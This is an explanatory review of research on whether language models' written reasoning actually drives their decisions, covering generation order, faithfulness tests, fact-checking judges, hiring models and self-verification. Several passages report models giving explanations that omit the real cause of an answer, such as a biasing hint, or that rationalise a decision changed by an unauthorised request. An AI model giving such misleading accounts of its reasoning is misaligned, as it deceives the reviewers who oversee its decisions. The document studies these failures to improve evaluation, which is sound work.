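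*Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions* (Liang, Rippe and colleagues, 2026) shows that the better order also depends on the model. Two models with about 7 billion parameters judged whether a picture supported a statement, contradicted it or did neither. For contradictions, Qwen-VL had an F1 score of 79.2% when it gave its reasons first and 52.1% when it answered first. LLaVA did better when it answered first, scoring 75.6% compared with 62.4% when it gave its reasons first. After further training on examples with explanations, both models' F1 scores for contradictions differed by less than three points between the two orders.

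Another of their tasks shows how a change of order can look like a change in ability. Qwen-VL had to choose which of two images matched a caption:

| | Correct when the first image matched | Correct when the second image matched | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons first | 71.5% | 55.5% | 63.5% |
| Answer first | 42.5% | 82.5% | 62.5% |

Reversing the order changed which image the model tended to choose, but hardly affected how often it was right overall. A company that tested only one kind of case could wrongly conclude that one order was much better.

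Agreement between the two orders is doubtful evidence that explanations reflect the model's reasoning, although Liang and colleagues treat it as a sign that they do. A model that ignored its explanations completely would also give the same answer in both orders. In one image task, LLaVA gave the same answer in both orders 98.7% of the time and was right 0.8% of the time, because it nearly always chose the first image. If the answer changes when the reasons come first, writing them may have influenced it. Formatting may also explain part of the difference, since the reasons-first outputs more often broke the required format, which made the answers harder for code to extract.

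### How large an effect counts?

Even trivial changes to a prompt can alter many scores. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) asked language models to write feedback and then give a score from 1 to 5. Listing the score descriptions in a different order, or replacing the numbers with letters or Roman numerals, changed about 16% to 28% of GPT-4o's scores. Averaged over all answers, the change was at most about a third of a point. So if moving the justification changes a fifth of a company's scores, the cause may be a general sensitivity to the prompt rather than the order of reasoning.

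*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) gives a measure that also allows for chance. It takes the share of verdicts that change when the prompt is altered and subtracts the share that change when the judge receives the same prompt again. Suppose the invented company reverses the fields for 200 files and 50 leadership scores change, while 16 change when it repeats the original prompt. The excess is 25% − 8%, or 17 percentage points. The company could run the same test with the score descriptions in a different order, to see whether the position of the justification matters more than an arbitrary edit. To find out whether putting the justification before or after the score gives better scores, it would also need scores from people who had read the files.

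Lukassen and colleagues studied typed decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. In their "decomposed" format, the model answers a separate question for each of six criteria, and code averages the six probabilities. Because the model writes no justification, this format cannot test whether one should come before the score. Each model's average bias differed by at most 4.1 points between this format and two others, so dividing the question into criteria made little difference by itself.

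In the study by Lukassen and colleagues, Qwen3.8-27B wrote a short explanation before each verdict. It changed 6 in 100 verdicts beyond chance when the prompt claimed that most people preferred the worse answer. Two typed decision models built on Qwen3.8-27B, which gave no written reasons, changed 26 and 27 in 100. Writing reasons first may have protected Qwen3.8-27B, but the typed models had also been trained further and gave their verdicts in a different way. Lukassen and colleagues say that their design cannot separate these causes.

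## Do the written steps determine the final decision?

If a model's answer depends on the reasoning it has written, changing that reasoning should sometimes change the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes two routes from a prompt to an answer, one that goes through the written reasoning and one that bypasses it. Reading the written reasoning can't show which route the model took, so researchers alter the reasoning or the prompt and check whether the answer changes.

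### Three tests

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced two tests that later studies have adapted. In the study, a 175-billion-parameter model answered multiple-choice questions from eight collections after writing chains of thought that averaged four sentences.

In one test, researchers removed all of the model's reasoning, then restored it one sentence at a time from the beginning, asking for an answer at each stage. If the model gives the same answer with no reasoning as with all of it, it probably didn't need the reasoning to reach that answer.

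The other test inserts a mistake into the model's reasoning to see whether it carries through to the answer. In one question, 30% of a population owned a television and 24% of those owners had at least four. The model correctly multiplied the two figures to get 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in its reasoning and let it continue, it calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%.

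The last two columns below show how much each change affected the answers, from 0 (no answer changed) to 1 (every answer changed), averaged over the places where the researchers cut or altered the text.

| Questions | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Effect of cutting | Effect of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Logic questions from a civil service exam | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
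| Exam questions from 57 subjects | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Easy school science | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The written reasoning strongly affected answers to algebra questions but hardly affected answers to easy science questions. Lanham and colleagues suggest that a model relies more on its written reasoning when it can't do the task without it. In line with this, they found that reasoning was less faithful in larger models on most tasks, and less faithful on easier sums. On the logic questions, the reasoning often changed the answer but hardly affected how many answers were right.

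If the same holds for hiring, the steps will have the least influence on the decisions that are easiest for the model. A company that switched to a more capable model might get better decisions but a less informative record of how they were made.

If a model's answer stays the same after a mistake is added to its reasoning, the model may have ignored the reasoning, or it may have noticed the mistake and corrected it, possibly without writing the correction down. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) cites mathematics problems in which a model wrote an error in one step and then continued as if it had written the right figure. *RFEval* (2026), which inserts altered reasoning into the outputs of newer models, links these silent corrections to tasks in which the model can't reach a conclusion until the error is removed. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), cutting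 the reasoning tests whether the model needs it, while adding a mistake tests whether the reasoning constrains what the model writes next.

A third test, introduced by Turpin and colleagues in 2023, leaves the reasoning alone and adds a biasing hint to the prompt. In one version, they reordered the options in the worked examples so that the correct answer was always "A". GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose the option that the pattern favoured, and their explanations never mentioned the pattern. When the favoured option was wrong, the models still wrote detailed arguments for it. In another version, the user suggests an answer. If the suggestion changes the model's answer and the reasoning doesn't mention it, the reasoning has left out a cause of the answer.

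### Through the text or around it

Reasoning can do well on the first two tests and badly on the third. For example, a hint may distort the reasoning, and the distorted reasoning may then fully determine the answer.

Suppose the invented company has its model write the justification before the leadership score. Let q(x, j) be the average score over many runs when the context contains file x and justification j. File x has Amina Yusuf's name on it, and x′ is the same file with Claire Bennett's. The model wrote j for Yusuf and j′ for Bennett, and neither text mentions a name. Code can also pair Yusuf's file with Bennett's justification, which splits the gap between the two applicants into two parts:

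q(x′, j′) − q(x, j) = [q(x′, j′) − q(x, j′)] + [q(x, j′) − q(x, j)]

The first bracket changes only the name, which measures the name's direct effect on the score, while the second changes only the justification, which measures the name's effect through the justification. If Bennett's file averages 3.4, Yusuf's file averages 2.4, and Yusuf's file with Bennett's justification averages 3.2, then 0.2 of the 1.0 gap is direct and 0.8 comes through the justification. In this case the score depends heavily on the justification, and it is also biased because the name changed what the model wrote.

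Researchers disagree about whether to call such reasoning faithful. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. For answers that failed the hint test, it replaces the whole chain of thought with three dots and asks the model again. If the answer changes, this measure counts the original reasoning as faithful, since the model was using it. Reasoning that omits a hint can therefore still affect the answer. But a reviewer who reads the justification for Yusuf's score wants to know why the score is low, and a text that leaves out the name misleads the reviewer even if that text accounts for most of the gap.

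Lanham and colleagues also tested two ways in which reasoning could help a model for reasons other than its stated content. A longer text gives the model more computation before it answers, but replacing the reasoning with rows of dots didn't improve accuracy. The wording could also carry information that people can't read, but accuracy stayed about the same when another model paraphrased the reasoning, so the exact phrasing didn't seem to matter. They treat each test as ruling out one way the reasoning could be unfaithful, not as proof that it is faithful.

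### Subquestions in one context or several

In a staged decision, the designer chooses both the format of the steps and what each model call receives. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) compared the effects of these two choices. The study tested one model, built on the same base as Claude 1.3, on 300 questions from each of four collections. Two collections had questions that required several facts to answer, one covered school science, and one asked about common misconceptions.

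The model answered each question in three ways: by writing an ordinary chain of thought, by writing and answering subquestions in a single context, and by answering each subquestion in a separate context. For example, it could split the question of whether the band The Shins formed before the band Paramore into subquestions about when each band formed. In the third method, the model listed the subquestions in one call and answered each in a new call that did not include the original question. It could then revise the remaining subquestions based on the answers. A final call included the original question and all the subquestions with their answers.

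| | Chain of thought | Subquestions in one context | Subquestions in separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers changed by an inserted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Sensitivity to cutting (higher means more) | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Change in accuracy when the user suggests a wrong answer | −21.3 points | −29.1 points | −9.2 points |
| Change in accuracy when every example has the answer "A" | −1.2 points | −2.8 points | +2.1 points |
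| Average of the two changes | −11.3 points | −16.0 points | −3.6 points |

When the model answered subquestions within one context, its final answer depended more on the written text than it did with a chain of thought, since a mistake in the text changed three times as many answers. But this format did not reduce bias from the user's suggestion, which lowered accuracy more than it did with a chain of thought. Both losses exceeded the 16.6 points that the same model lost when it answered directly after seeing examples. Answering the subquestions in separate contexts reduced the loss to 9.2 points.

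This is expected, because a call that receives only "When was the band The Shins formed?" contains no suggestion to follow. The suggestion can still influence which subquestions the model asks, and in the final call it may lead the model to disregard answers that don't fit. Either effect could explain the remaining loss.

The invented company is unlikely to keep Yusuf's name from affecting her scores by dividing an output into headed fields. It has to separate the information that each call receives. Even so, a leadership score, unlike the question of when a band formed, doesn't have a short factual answer that needs no other context.

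The evidence for separate contexts comes almost entirely from the suggested-answer hint, although the average alone does not show this. The other hint had little effect on any of the three methods, and Radhakrishnan and colleagues attribute the 2.1-point gain to noise.

The results for inserted mistakes also have an explanation largely unrelated to faithfulness. A chain of thought often repeats information, so one altered sentence may contradict the others, which can help the model recover. But if the subanswers are two dates and one is wrong, little else in the text points to the right answer. A verdict that closely follows its steps will therefore also reflect mistakes in them.

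Answering subquestions in separate contexts lowered accuracy by 4.2 points compared with a chain of thought. The model sometimes wrote subquestions that nobody could answer without the original question, and then asked them again. Sometimes the answers supported more than one option, and the model picked one without explaining why. Radhakrishnan and colleagues thought that training a model to divide up questions might reduce the loss in accuracy.

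Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. Studies of such models have mostly used hints. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier work in which three reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, were substantially more faithful than ordinary models, though that work tested only hints about what the user believed. But *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* cites a result in which reasoning models mentioned their reliance on a hint less than 20% of the time. *RFEval* reports that faithfulness varies widely between models and between tasks, and that accuracy does not predict it. It is therefore unclear whether reasoning models need separate contexts as much as the 2023 model did, or less.

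### When the evidence points both ways

A verdict can also contradict a step that the model wrote correctly. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) studied this with model judges that check factual claims. The judges could answer that the evidence supported a claim, refuted it, conflicted, or was insufficient. The main test used 285 claims from AVeriTeC, a collection of real claims with human-gathered evidence, and 150 of them were labelled "conflicting". Every judge received all the evidence, so a one-sided verdict couldn't be due to a failed search.

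One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen in the body. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a caveat about patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for a long time. A panel of three models returned "refutes" with an average confidence of 0.96.

Four newer judges took one side on some of the claims labelled conflicting: Mistral Small 4 on 21%, GPT-5.6 Terra on 29%, Claude Sonnet 5 on 30% and gpt-oss-120b on 48%. They did so even though the prompt described in detail when to answer "conflicting", included an instruction not to reduce such cases to "refutes", and gave three examples. When the prompt only named and briefly defined the four labels, the rates rose to between 59% and 64%.

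To find out whether the judges had missed the conflict, Xu gave each of them the same evidence in a new context and asked only whether it contained important support for the claim and important evidence against it, with a quotation for each. GPT-5.6 Terra found both for 29 of the 44 claims on which it had wrongly taken a side, and Claude Sonnet 5 for 28 of 45. When the judges had correctly taken a side, they reported a conflict in only 7.5% and 11.6% of cases respectively, so they weren't simply agreeing with the question.

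The other two judges often failed to recognise a conflict in this test even when their own verdict had been "conflicting", so Xu draws no conclusion about them. The results show that the first two could recognise the conflict when the prompt directed them to it, but not that they had recognised it while producing the verdict.

Xu then made the recognition a separate step. One call listed the evidence for and against the claim. A second call received the claim, the evidence and the list, and gave the verdict. This corrected about half of the earlier errors but produced new ones. The table counts one-sided verdicts on claims labelled conflicting. The number of new errors can be calculated from the other counts.

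| Judge | Errors without the list | Corrected | New | Errors with the list | Change in false "conflicting" verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 44 | 24 | 7 | 27 | +11 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 45 | 20 | 8 | 33 | +3 points |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72 | 30 | 16 | 58 | 0 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 32 | 14 | 19 | 37 | −5 points |

The last column covers claims whose evidence pointed one way. GPT-5.6 Terra wrongly called 9% of these claims conflicting without the list and 20% with it, so much of its apparent improvement came from using the label more often. Only gpt-oss-120b clearly became better at telling the two kinds of claim apart. Mistral Small 4 made slightly more errors with the list, though chance could explain the increase.

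When the models erred, their own lists often contained evidence against the verdict that followed. This was true of 18 of GPT-5.6 Terra's 27 remaining errors and 23 of Claude Sonnet 5's 33, with typically two such items per list. The shares were lower for the open models, at 27 of 58 and 13 of 37. A reviewer could see from such a list that there was something to question, which the verdict alone would not show.

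A fixed rule for combining the steps could guarantee that the verdict follows from them. Xu had a model divide each claim into parts and record whether the evidence supported each part, refuted it or was mixed. The rule returned "supports" only if the evidence supported every important part, and "refutes" only if it refuted every one. On claims with one-sided evidence, accuracy was 39%, compared with 78% for the panel of judges, because the rule didn't account for some parts of a claim mattering more than others.

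The parts were more useful when they were used only to change one-sided verdicts to "conflicting" where some part was mixed. Accuracy on the one-sided claims was then 65%, and the panel took a side on 10% of conflicting claims instead of 19%.

A majority vote can also hide disagreement. In 13 of 27 errors by the panel, one of its three models had declined to take a side and the other two outvoted it. An organisation that stored only the majority verdict would lose the abstention, which is a useful warning that the verdict may be wrong.

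### How far to trust the result

Xu calls these verdicts errors because they differ from the labels in the collection, but the labels may be unreliable. Two people independently reviewed 20 of the claims to decide which should keep the label "conflicting". One chose three and the other chose two, with no overlap. Xu didn't complete the larger review planned next. A careful fact-checker might well call the claim about masks false and add a note about lung disease. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that a list of counter-evidence doesn't determine a model's verdict than that the verdict was wrong.

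Xu also disabled the models' reasoning where possible and otherwise kept it to a minimum. The models wrote one to three sentences before each verdict. Longer reasoning might have led them to reconsider, but the study doesn't show whether it would have.

Differences of a few points mean little here. Xu ran gpt-oss-120b through two hosting services with the same prompt and settings, and the verdicts differed on 22% of claims. On conflicting claims, 48% of verdicts were one-sided with one service and 39% with the other.

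The second run also recorded how likely the model was to write each possible verdict, which Xu hoped would show whether "conflicting" had been a close second. By the time the model reached the verdict, the word it chose almost always had a probability of 1. In all 57 errors, "conflicting" wasn't among the 20 most likely continuations. The sentences before the verdict had already determined it. The reasoning therefore seems to determine the decision, but those sentences could themselves be a rationalisation.

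### Scores that move while the recommendation stays put

Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) found a different kind of mismatch in hiring. For *Can AI Judge You?*, they tested four open-weight models on 210 artificial résumés for 14 jobs. They started with a résumé that had every required qualification, then removed up to three of these or added up to three that the employer preferred but did not require. In separate calls, they asked each model to score the résumé from 0 to 100 and to shortlist or reject it, and repeated each request 20 times.

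For a software engineering job, MiniMax-M3 gave the original résumé an average score of 72.0. The average fell to 59.5 when three required qualifications were missing and rose to 81.2 with three extra ones. The model shortlisted every version every time.

This doesn't necessarily mean that the model based the score and the recommendation on different things. Roy and colleagues looked for the cutoff score that best reproduced each model's decisions, and for MiniMax-M3 it was 53. All three averages are above this, so the recommendation agrees with the score but is much coarser. An employer should be concerned that the model shortlisted someone who lacked three qualifications listed as essential in the advertisement. The model's pass mark differed from the company's, and nobody would have learned this from the recommendations.

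The two outputs agreed less in other models. Roy and colleagues measured agreement by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of shortlisted cases and the share of rejected cases that the cutoff predicts correctly. It was 99% for Nemotron-3-Ultra and 92% for MiniMax-M3, but only about 80% for GPT-OSS-120B and 78% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The best cutoffs ranged from 53 to 73, so a company that replaced its model would also need a new cutoff.

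A more detailed step doesn't necessarily explain the score either. When Roy and colleagues asked the models to mark each qualification as present, absent or unclear, MiniMax-M3 detected only 26% of the missing requirements, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro detected 87%. Yet in the engineering example, the removals had lowered MiniMax-M3's score by more than 12 points. A reviewer would have had trouble understanding that drop from a checklist that marked most qualifications as present.

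Roy and colleagues also tried to manipulate the decisions, for example by having a user without the necessary authority ask the model to shortlist someone. In 93 of 2,191 comparisons, the decision changed in the direction of the request. The justification had a new problem in all 93 cases, compared with 8 of the 2,098 in which the decision stayed the same. Some such problem was almost inevitable, since nothing in the résumé had changed to support a new decision. In one case, the model changed a requirement from "not met" to "met" on the same résumé and wrote a matching explanation, which shows that a record can stay consistent even when something outside it has changed the decision.

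Checks that compare steps only with each other have the same weakness. *ReFIne* (2025) uses a model judge to check whether another model's reasoning follows the plan, facts and interpretation of the problem which that model wrote down beforehand. This can expose reasoning that departs from the plan, but it can't show that the plan guided the reasoning, because both could be rationalisations.

### Decisions that change because an answer comes next

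A model's verdict can follow a written step exactly and still differ from the verdict it would have given if the prompt had asked only for a verdict. Jang, Jun and Lee (2026), in *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure*, found this in assistants that store their users' preferences. These assistants have to judge when a preference applies. For example, an assistant whose user likes jokes should probably leave them out of a letter to a court.

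Four models first only labelled each preference "apply" or "suppress". They then wrote the labels, followed by a response to the user, in a single call. On one set of cases, Ministral-3-8B correctly suppressed 84% of the unsuitable preferences when it only had to label them, and 19% when it also had to respond. In 10 of the 12 combinations of model and case set, the labels were worse overall when the model also had to respond.

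The responses mostly followed the labels, including the wrong ones. In 11 of the 12 combinations, responses followed a wrong label more often than they ignored a right one. Checking whether the response matched the recorded decision would have revealed few problems. Two models with reasoning switched on made the same kind of error.

To find the cause, Jang and colleagues measured how strongly a model leaned towards "apply" at the moment it chose a label:

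s = log p(apply) − log p(suppress)

A positive s means that the model is more likely to write "apply". The experiment compared a prompt that asked only for labels with one that also announced a response, and measured s before the model had written any of that response. For Ministral-3-8B on the same set of cases, announcing a response raised the average s by 3.0. Announcing a trivial second task, writing "Task completed.", raised it by only 0.1, so having a second task does not by itself explain the larger shift.

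Suitable preferences still tended to get higher values of s than unsuitable ones, about as reliably as before, but the values as a whole had shifted towards "apply". Subtracting from s a constant estimated on other cases raised the share of unsuitable preferences that Ministral-3-8B suppressed from 15% to 71% on the held-out test cases.

They also moved the labelling into a separate call and passed the finished labels to the call that wrote the response. A model judge rated from 1 to 10 how much unsuitable preferences showed up in the responses. On the first set of cases, where the preferences were explicit, the ratings fell for all four models, including from about 8.6 to 2.7 for Ministral-3-8B. Where the model had to infer the preferences from earlier conversation, the ratings fell for two models and rose for the other two.

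Jang and colleagues expect similar shifts wherever a model has to judge and write in the same prompt, but they tested only stored preferences. Many employers would find it convenient to have one model call score an applicant and draft the letter to her. The invented company could check whether asking for the letter changes the scores by scoring the same files twice, with and without that request in the prompt.

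## Can a verification step catch errors made earlier?

Each step in a staged decision is another chance to make a mistake. If four steps are each right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent, all four are right about 81% of the time (0.95⁴ = 0.81). But errors tend to occur together, because a mistake in one step can cause another. For example, a summary that wrongly says an applicant "helped run a team" makes a low leadership score more likely. The share of files with no errors would be 95% if all the errors fell in the same files, and 80% if they all fell in different files. Some errors do no harm, such as a score that is one point too low for an applicant who passes anyway.

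A verification step can catch some of these errors, but it raises false alarms too. Suppose the invented company makes 1,000 decisions, 100 of them wrong, and its check catches 60% of the wrong decisions but flags 5% of the sound ones. The check flags 60 wrong decisions and 45 sound ones, and misses 40 wrong ones. If a person reviews all 105 flagged decisions and judges them correctly, only the 40 missed errors remain. But if code reverses every flagged decision, the 45 false alarms become new errors, and the total falls only from 100 to 85.

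### Four kinds of check

"Verification" can mean several different tasks:

| Kind of check | What it involves in Amina Yusuf's case | What it can easily miss |
|---|---|---|
| Checking against the source | comparing "helped run a team" with the line in her file | facts that the summary leaves out |
| Re-deriving the result | scoring her leadership again from the file, without seeing the first score | a mistake that the model makes both times |
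| Criticising the draft | reading the score and its justification and looking for faults | a false account that is consistent and persuasive |
| Arguing the other side | making the best case for interviewing her | mistakes in her favour |

A critic's instructions can be neutral. The critic's prompt in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026), for example, tells the model not to assume the proposed answer is either correct or wrong, to list any demonstrable errors, and not to write a new answer. An opposing party's job, by contrast, is to look for weaknesses in one direction only.

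### Answering with the draft out of sight

Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, had a model check its own factual claims by re-deriving them. The procedure has four steps:

1. **Draft.** The model answers the request. In one example, it lists politicians born in New York and includes Hillary Clinton.
2. **Questions.** The model reads the draft and writes questions to test it, such as "Where was Hillary Clinton born?"
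3. **Answers.** The model answers the questions. It correctly gives Chicago as Clinton's birthplace.
4. **Revision.** The model receives the draft, the questions and the answers, and writes a new list without Clinton.

In the simplest version, the model wrote the questions and answers together, with the draft in its context. In two other versions, the calls that answered the questions did not receive the draft. The table shows results for Llama 65B. The first two columns give precision (the share of listed items that were correct), and the last gives an automatic rating of factual accuracy out of 100.

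| Version | People by profession and birthplace | Wikipedia categories | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| No verification | 0.17 | 0.12 | 55.9 |
| Draft in view | 0.29 | 0.15 | 60.8 |
| Draft hidden, all questions in one call | 0.36 | 0.21 | not reported |
| Draft hidden, one call per question | 0.32 | 0.22 | 63.7 |

Hiding the draft helped on all three tasks, although each list task had fewer than 60 questions. Dhuliawala and colleagues attribute the improvement to the model's tendency to repeat false statements already in its context. For the biographies, adding a call that explicitly compared each answer with the draft raised the rating further, to 71.4. Without that call, the model had to detect any contradictions while rewriting the text.

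On the Wikipedia categories, open questions gave higher precision than yes-or-no questions (0.22 against 0.19). In some examples, ChatGPT tended to agree with whatever fact a yes-or-no question contained. The company should therefore ask "What was the applicant's role in the team of six?" rather than "Did the applicant help run a team?"

The procedure also removed correct answers. On the birthplace task, the version with all the questions in one call cut the average number of wrong names per list by about three-quarters, from 2.95 to 0.68, but it also cut the number of right names by about a third, from 0.59 to 0.38.

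These figures are out of date, since current models know far more than Llama 65B did. But a checker still can't copy an answer it can't see. The method's other limitation also remains, because all the answers still come from the same model. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that the procedure may confirm a wrong answer if the model has no outside information. In hiring, the model knows nothing about Yusuf except what is in her file, so the call that answers the questions should include the file but not the summary.

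### Reviewing one's own answer

Criticising a draft has a poorer record. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked models to answer a question, review the answer for problems, and then answer again in light of the review. Accuracy usually fell:

| Model and task | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
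| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| Llama 2, school mathematics | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |

On the mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones. This is the same problem as the 45 false alarms. Earlier studies had reported that self-correction worked, but they had used the correct answers to decide when to stop. When Huang and colleagues did the same, GPT-4's accuracy in mathematics rose to 97.5%, because the model could not change a right answer to a wrong one. A company that needs a model to make decisions can't use this method, because it doesn't already know the right ones.

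Some of the declines are small. Huang and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 200 questions per task, so a difference of four percentage points is eight questions, and rewording the review request changed the results by a few points. They also tested a debate in which three copies of a model read and responded to each other's answers. With nine responses per question, the debate reached 83.0% accuracy in mathematics, while taking the most common of nine independent answers reached 88.2%. A fair test of a verification step should therefore compare it with repeating the task using the same number of model calls.

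Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, investigated whether models fail to correct errors because they can't recognise them or because something about the situation stops them. Tsui placed the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply, and measured how often the model still reached the right answer. The "blind spot" is:

1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

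A model's blind spot is the proportional drop in its correction rate when an error appears in its own reply instead of the user's message. If it recovers from 80 of 100 errors in the user's message but only 28 of the same errors in its own reply, the blind spot is 1 − 28/80, or 65%. The average for 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models often could have corrected the error but didn't. Tsui attributes this to training data, because ordinary examples of good answers hardly ever contain corrections, while text written by reasoning models contains many.

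But the researcher had planted those errors. When Tsui presented models' own errors as part of the user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models may have lacked the knowledge to catch some of the others. So a new context alone will not expose most of the mistakes a model makes on its own.

Reviewing work in a new context also had a modest benefit in a direct test. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, technical documents and presentation scripts. A review in a fresh session had an F1 score of 28.6%, compared with 21.7% for a second review in the session that had produced the work. A single review in the original session scored 27.1%, not significantly worse than the fresh review. An earlier version of the paper reported that the fresh review also had a clear advantage over the single review, but that result came from the first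 of several runs.

Models trained to reason do much of this checking without a separate step. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) reports that DeepSeek and Qwen3 models checked their own work on 73–96% of problems while solving them, compared with 1–2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. The older families gained something from a separate self-check, but the newer ones did not. So Huang's figures are a poor guide to how well current models reason, but a separate check by the same model may still add little.

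A company can also use a self-check to decide which cases a person should see, without changing any answers. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) tested this on school science questions. The AUC for telling right answers from wrong ones was about 0.77 for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters and 0.89 for one with 7 billion. When the larger model answered only the 80% of questions on which it scored highest, 27.1% of its answers were wrong, compared with 12.1% when it answered only the top half. A DeepSeek model of similar size was not a strong self-checker, so a company would have to test the model it uses.

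### Deciding again after looking for bias

Self-criticism seems to work better when the model is told which fault to look for. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026), three model judges each made a choice, analysed whether a named bias had influenced it, and then chose again. The biases included preferences for long answers, a confident tone and invented academic citations. Results improved in 20 of the 21 combinations of model and bias. Yin and colleagues argue that this doesn't contradict Huang's findings, because a biased judge may already be able to judge fairly and only need a prompt to do so.

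The approach was least convincing for invented citations. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the wrong answer in 106 of 500 cases, and the analysis led it to correct only 28 of them. It often recognised that the citation was invented and the claim false, but still concluded that its judgment had been unbiased. When it was warned about the bias before the first judgment, it avoided 62 of the 106 errors. The reported accuracy implies that the warning also caused about three new errors, but it still worked better than the analysis and needed no second pass. The analysis did better than the warning on the preference for long answers, with 98.6% accuracy against 95.2%.

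The company would also have to know which bias to name in the prompt. When the prompt mentioned only "any systematic bias", the analysis raised Claude's accuracy on the invented citations from 78.8% to 80.8%, compared with 84.4% when the prompt named the bias. All these tests used questions with right answers or checked whether a judge's choice stayed the same when the order changed, so they don't show how well a model can review a disputed leadership score.

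Yin and colleagues also varied whether they told the critic that the earlier judgment was its own or another model's, which changed the results by at most 0.8 percentage points. The judgment was in the prompt in both cases. Tsui found a much larger effect from changing where the error appeared in the conversation. Telling a model that someone else wrote a draft may therefore matter less than moving the draft out of the model's own reply.

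### A lawyer for the other side

*OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Jeong and Lee, 2026) uses a model acting as a defence lawyer to correct a known bias towards guilty verdicts. Models that predict criminal verdicts usually take the facts from written judgments, which tend to follow the prosecution's account. The paper's system decides in three stages: whether the act meets the definition of a crime, whether something such as self-defence justified it, and whether the defendant can be held responsible. At each stage, the model gives a first judgment, a second call to the same model writes objections as a defence lawyer, and a third call decides. If any stage favours the defendant, the system acquits and stops.

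In one real case, a man stabbed the defendant after a gambling dispute. Someone took the knife away, and the defendant held the attacker down with a knee on his neck for about ten minutes while calling the police twice. The attacker died. The first judgment was that the danger had ended when the attacker lost the knife, so the force was excessive. The lawyer pointed out that the attacker was still struggling and threatening to kill the defendant, and that the restraint had lasted only until the police came. The final judgment accepted self-defence. The objection relied only on facts already in the file, which the first judgment had given too little weight.

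The main comparison used Qwen-2.5-7B on Chinese cases. Another research team had produced the innocent ones by rewriting real cases.

| Version | Innocent defendants judged guilty | Guilty defendants acquitted |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 29.64% | 70.36% |
| Three stages | 17.86% | 78.21% |
| Three stages with a structured list of facts | 53.21% | 3.93% |
| The same with a lawyer at each stage | 10.71% | 33.93% |
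| A neutral critic in place of the lawyer | 55.71% | 5.71% |

The rate of wrongful convictions fell from 53.21% to 10.71%, but the rate of wrongful acquittals rose by 30 percentage points. Among 100 innocent and 100 guilty defendants, total errors would fall from about 57 to 45. But if only 10 of 100 defendants were innocent, total errors would rise from about 9 to 32. Jeong and Lee consider the trade-off worthwhile because a court can correct a wrongful acquittal but cannot undo a wrongful conviction. An employer would have to decide how many unnecessary interviews it would accept to avoid rejecting one good applicant.

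The lawyer may not account for the whole fall. In a separate test, removing only the lawyer from the full system gave 27.86% wrongful convictions and 37.14% wrongful acquittals. By that comparison, the lawyer reduced both kinds of error but accounted for only 17 of the 42.5 points. Jeong and Lee do not explain why this version's results differ so much from those of the three-stage version in the table.

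The poor result for the neutral critic suggests that a model asked whether an argument is sound will often approve it. But an opponent can overcorrect. When Jeong and Lee added the lawyer to a model they had specially trained to recognise innocence, it acquitted 98.93% of the guilty defendants.

On real South Korean cases, the full system reduced Qwen's wrongful convictions from 84.49% to 16.69%, but its wrongful acquittals rose from 9.99% to 31.29%. The benefit depended heavily on the model. Wrongful convictions fell from 76.75% to 61.95% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and only from 59.71% to 58.46% with GPT-4.1-mini. With Llama-3.1-8B, they rose from 36.73% to 46.39%.

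Some of Qwen's acquittals came from labels that contradicted its written reasoning, and had little to do with the objections. It wrongly acquitted 404 defendants in the South Korean cases, 370 of them at the first stage. In about 68% of those 370, the act met the definition of the crime according to Qwen's written reasoning, but its label was "no". The same fault could also have produced some of the correct acquittals. Comparing the reasoning with the label would catch these contradictions and would not require legal knowledge.

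### Looking things up and running code

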